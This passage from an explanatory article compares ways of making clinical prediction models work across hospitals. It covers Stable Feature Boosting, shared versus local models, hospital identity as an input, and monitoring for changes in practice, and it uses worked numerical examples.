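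Their definition of "invariant" also differs from the one used so far. It requires a feature's own distribution to be the same in every domain, but doesn't require the same of its relation to the outcome. A severity score would count as domain-specific if one hospital had sicker patients, even if a given score meant the same risk at every hospital. Some of the benefit of "domain-specific" features could therefore come from features that an invariance method would keep anyway.

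On the colored-background digits, accuracy was 65.7% with invariant features alone and 89.7% with the full method. But the researchers had designed the test so that each digit's background matched its background in one of the training domains. Across seven standard image collections, none from hospitals, the full method averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ERM.

### Learning local habits without outcomes

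Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, object that Bui and colleagues use unstable features the same way at a new site as at the training sites, which is unsafe by definition. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, learns how to use those features at the new site from records without outcomes.

Suppose Hospital C has the same sign and checkbox, and nobody knows what the box means there. C's records show that 30% of ticked patients have a positive sign. If a share p of ticked patients deteriorate, the sign should be positive for 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to 0.30 gives p = 0.10, so C evidently uses the box as B does. The method then combines the two clues:

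logit P(Y | sign, box) = logit P(Y | sign) + logit P(Y | box) − logit P(Y)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. A patient with a positive sign and a ticked box has a 25% risk. With a positive sign and no tick, the risk is 96%. Accuracy at C rises from 75% to 90% before anyone there has recorded an outcome. A weaker sign would also work, but the calculation would need more patients.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that this works with enough unlabeled data under the following assumptions:

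- The relation between the stable features and the outcome is the same at the new site.
- The stable features still help to predict the outcome there.
- Among patients with the same outcome, the stable and unstable features are unrelated.
- The stable model's probabilities are accurate.

The third assumption fails if staff at C simply tick the box whenever they see a positive sign. Every ticked patient then has a positive sign, and the equation gives p = 1.5. The method caps this at 1 and treats deterioration as certain, although the true risk is 75%.

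The first assumption rules out many policy effects. Suppose C has a protocol that halves the risk of deterioration and starts after staff have recorded the sign and the box. The unlabeled records look the same whether or not the protocol works, so the method makes the same predictions in both cases. The method can learn from such records that charting habits have changed, but not that treatment has improved.

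In the colored-digit task, where the relationship between color and label reverses in the test data, Stable Feature Boosting reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for IRM and 27.9% for ERM. A model trained on labeled test data reached 89.9%. Stable Feature Boosting also did well in a simulation that violated the third assumption, so that assumption may be stricter than necessary. But on the tumor images in Camelyon17, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning. In the prostate experiment by Diaz and colleagues, Stable Feature Boosting scored 85.4, slightly above MaskGen's 84.7.

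Other methods for adapting without outcome data make different assumptions. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) assumes the causal factors are equally common at the new site, so the patient mix must not change in ways that matter for the outcome. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) reports that several earlier methods are brittle when hospitals differ in complex ways.

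A study of blood-cell images shows how a simple correction can go wrong when the mix of cells changes. The usual correction subtracts each feature's average at the new site. Suppose a feature averages +1 for neutrophils (the most common white blood cell) and −1 for lymphocytes, and a new scanner adds 2 to every reading. If the cells are half and half, the new average is 2, and subtracting it removes exactly the scanner's effect. If 90% are neutrophils, the average is 2.8, and subtracting it leaves neutrophils at 0.2, close to the dividing line, because the correction also removes part of the real difference in cell mix.

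Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) found this pattern with 15 image models and four datasets in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* The correction helped when cell types were balanced, but with a realistic mix it lowered the F1 score (from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed cells and false alarms) by 0.07. A version that first predicts each cell's type and gives every type equal weight raised the score by 0.059 on average, but still made results worse in 29 of 270 combinations of model and test condition.

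### One shared model or one per hospital?

A hospital that has its own outcome data can train a model on it. Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, compared this with several ways of sharing a model. The models predicted from the first hour of an emergency visit whether staff would admit the patient. The study used 288,962 visits at three hospitals with different admission rates: Boston Children's Hospital (19.1%), Children's Hospital Los Angeles (7.9%) and South Shore Hospital, a general hospital in Massachusetts (26.9%).

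The researchers trained on 70% of visits and tested on the rest. They trained one model on pooled visits from all three hospitals. They trained others on visits from a single hospital and applied them elsewhere unchanged. For a hybrid version, they selected the 20 most useful features using one hospital's data, then fitted a new model to those features using another hospital's data. The table gives the AUCs.

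| | Boston | Los Angeles | South Shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Features from another hospital, fitted locally | 0.87–0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Model from another hospital, unchanged | 0.62–0.64 | 0.62–0.85 | 0.65–0.74 |

(A footnote in the paper describes the pooled model as trained in Boston alone, but that contradicts the methods section and the scores.)

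The large loss came from using another hospital's fitted relations, not its list of features. Even the two children's hospitals' models were not interchangeable. Boston's model scored 0.85 in Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles model scored only 0.62 in Boston.

In earlier work, the same team had found features whose predictive value depended on local routine. At one hospital, a calcium test predicted admission because staff ordered it as part of a standard set for the sickest patients. At another, staff measured height almost exclusively in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. Staff also decide whom to admit, so local policy is part of the outcome, and a model for planning beds should reflect that policy.

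The pooled model did as well as the local ones, but it had trained on visits from every hospital where the researchers tested it. The result supports sharing a model among known hospitals, but is little evidence of how the model would do at a new one. Barak-Corren and colleagues expect that models for tasks such as reading radiology images would mostly work without local customization, but the X-ray results of Zech and colleagues are a reason to doubt that.

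In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of three German hospitals, using the same design throughout. The average AUC at discharge was 0.948 on past records and 0.942 in live use during the first half of 2021. When they ran the data logged from each live model through the other two hospitals' models, the average AUC fell to 0.863. The largest drop was 0.205, for a kidney-injury model.

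These figures probably overstate the models' practical value, because most of the relevant events have already happened by discharge. At the end of the admission day, when a warning is more useful, the average live AUC was 0.831. The outcomes were also each hospital's own diagnosis codes, so learning local coding habits raises a local model's score. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that supplies the software, conclude that each hospital should have its own model. They did not test a pooled model, although one performed just as well in the emergency study.

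In both studies, including local patients in the training data helped, as Zhang and colleagues also found with X-rays. Neither study shows that a hospital must train only on its own patients.

### The hospital's identity as an input

A shared model can use site-specific information directly if one of its inputs is the hospital's identity. In a logistic regression, the simplest version gives each hospital h its own baseline:

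log-odds of the outcome = α_h + β·x

Here x is the patient's features, β is their shared weights and α_h is the hospital's baseline. A separate baseline for each hospital would not help with the checkbox, because half the patients deteriorate at each of A and B. The weight on the box must also depend on the hospital, which decision trees and neural networks can learn on their own. If a model is trained on equal numbers of patients from A and B without the hospital's identity, the box is useless on average and the model is right for 75% of patients. A model that is also given the hospital's identity can follow the box at A, reverse it at B and be right for 90%.

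Neither Barak-Corren and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested hospital identity as an explicit input. But the pooled emergency model could use features such as ZIP codes, which may have let it distinguish the hospitals. An explicit hospital column is at least easier to inspect and remove than a metal token that a network has learned to recognize.

The baseline α_h absorbs every difference that the other inputs leave unexplained. In the earlier sepsis example, it would fit the death rates of 30% at A and 15% at B exactly, whether B's protocol works or B just has milder cases. As with the asthma score, a doctor can't use it to decide who could safely go untreated.

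α_h has no learned value for a new hospital, so the prediction there can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. For example, the software might represent Hospitals A and B with a single column that is 1 for B and 0 for A. If a programmer leaves that column at 0 for Hospital C, the model predicts 30% mortality there. If the column is 1 for A and 0 for B, leaving it at 0 gives 15%.

Instead of the hospital's identity, a model can use facts about the hospital, such as whether it has the protocol and which blood analyzer it uses. Unlike the identity, these inputs have values at hospital C. With only two hospitals, though, the protocol column carries the same information as the identity.

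A learned baseline also goes out of date. If hospital A adopts a protocol that halves its mortality, the model keeps predicting 30% when the true rate is 15%. If A starts using the checkbox as B does, accuracy there falls from 90% to 10%, whereas the bedside sign alone would give 75%. The hospital's identity stays the same through either change, so nobody can detect the change from that input.

### Known site, local outcomes and monitoring

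Site-specific information is therefore safest in a model built for a particular hospital that supplied some of the training data. A developer who plans to sell the model to unknown hospitals has much more reason to give up accuracy for stability, or at least to offer a version without the site-specific inputs.

The hospital also needs outcomes for some of its own patients. Fifty patients may be enough to find out what a checkbox means, since the checkbox would match the outcome for about 45 of them under A's habit and about 5 under B's. Learning subtler relations takes many more patients, and the number available determines whether to keep, refit or replace an external model, as in the intensive care study by Londschien and colleagues. *AutoAdapt* (2026) adapts existing models with a small group of local patients and evaluates the result on different patients from the same site.

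Local outcomes also help correct a model's predicted probabilities. In the study by Sharma and Tapadiva, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.004 on the original dataset and 0.35 on the others. A correction fitted to the original data reduced the larger gap only to 0.32, while one fitted to labeled data from the new source reduced it to 0.07.

Finally, someone has to monitor for changes in practice. Some can be detected before outcomes are known. At A, 70% of ticked patients normally have a positive sign, and that share would drop to 30% if staff began using the box as B does. A protocol that changes only survival can be detected only from outcomes. If the model predicts 30% mortality and 15 of the next 100 patients die, the shortfall is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Detecting a smaller fall, from 30% to 27%, with 80% power would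 take about 1,800 patients. The hospital's records may not show whether better care or milder cases caused the drop, but the forecasts need correcting either way.
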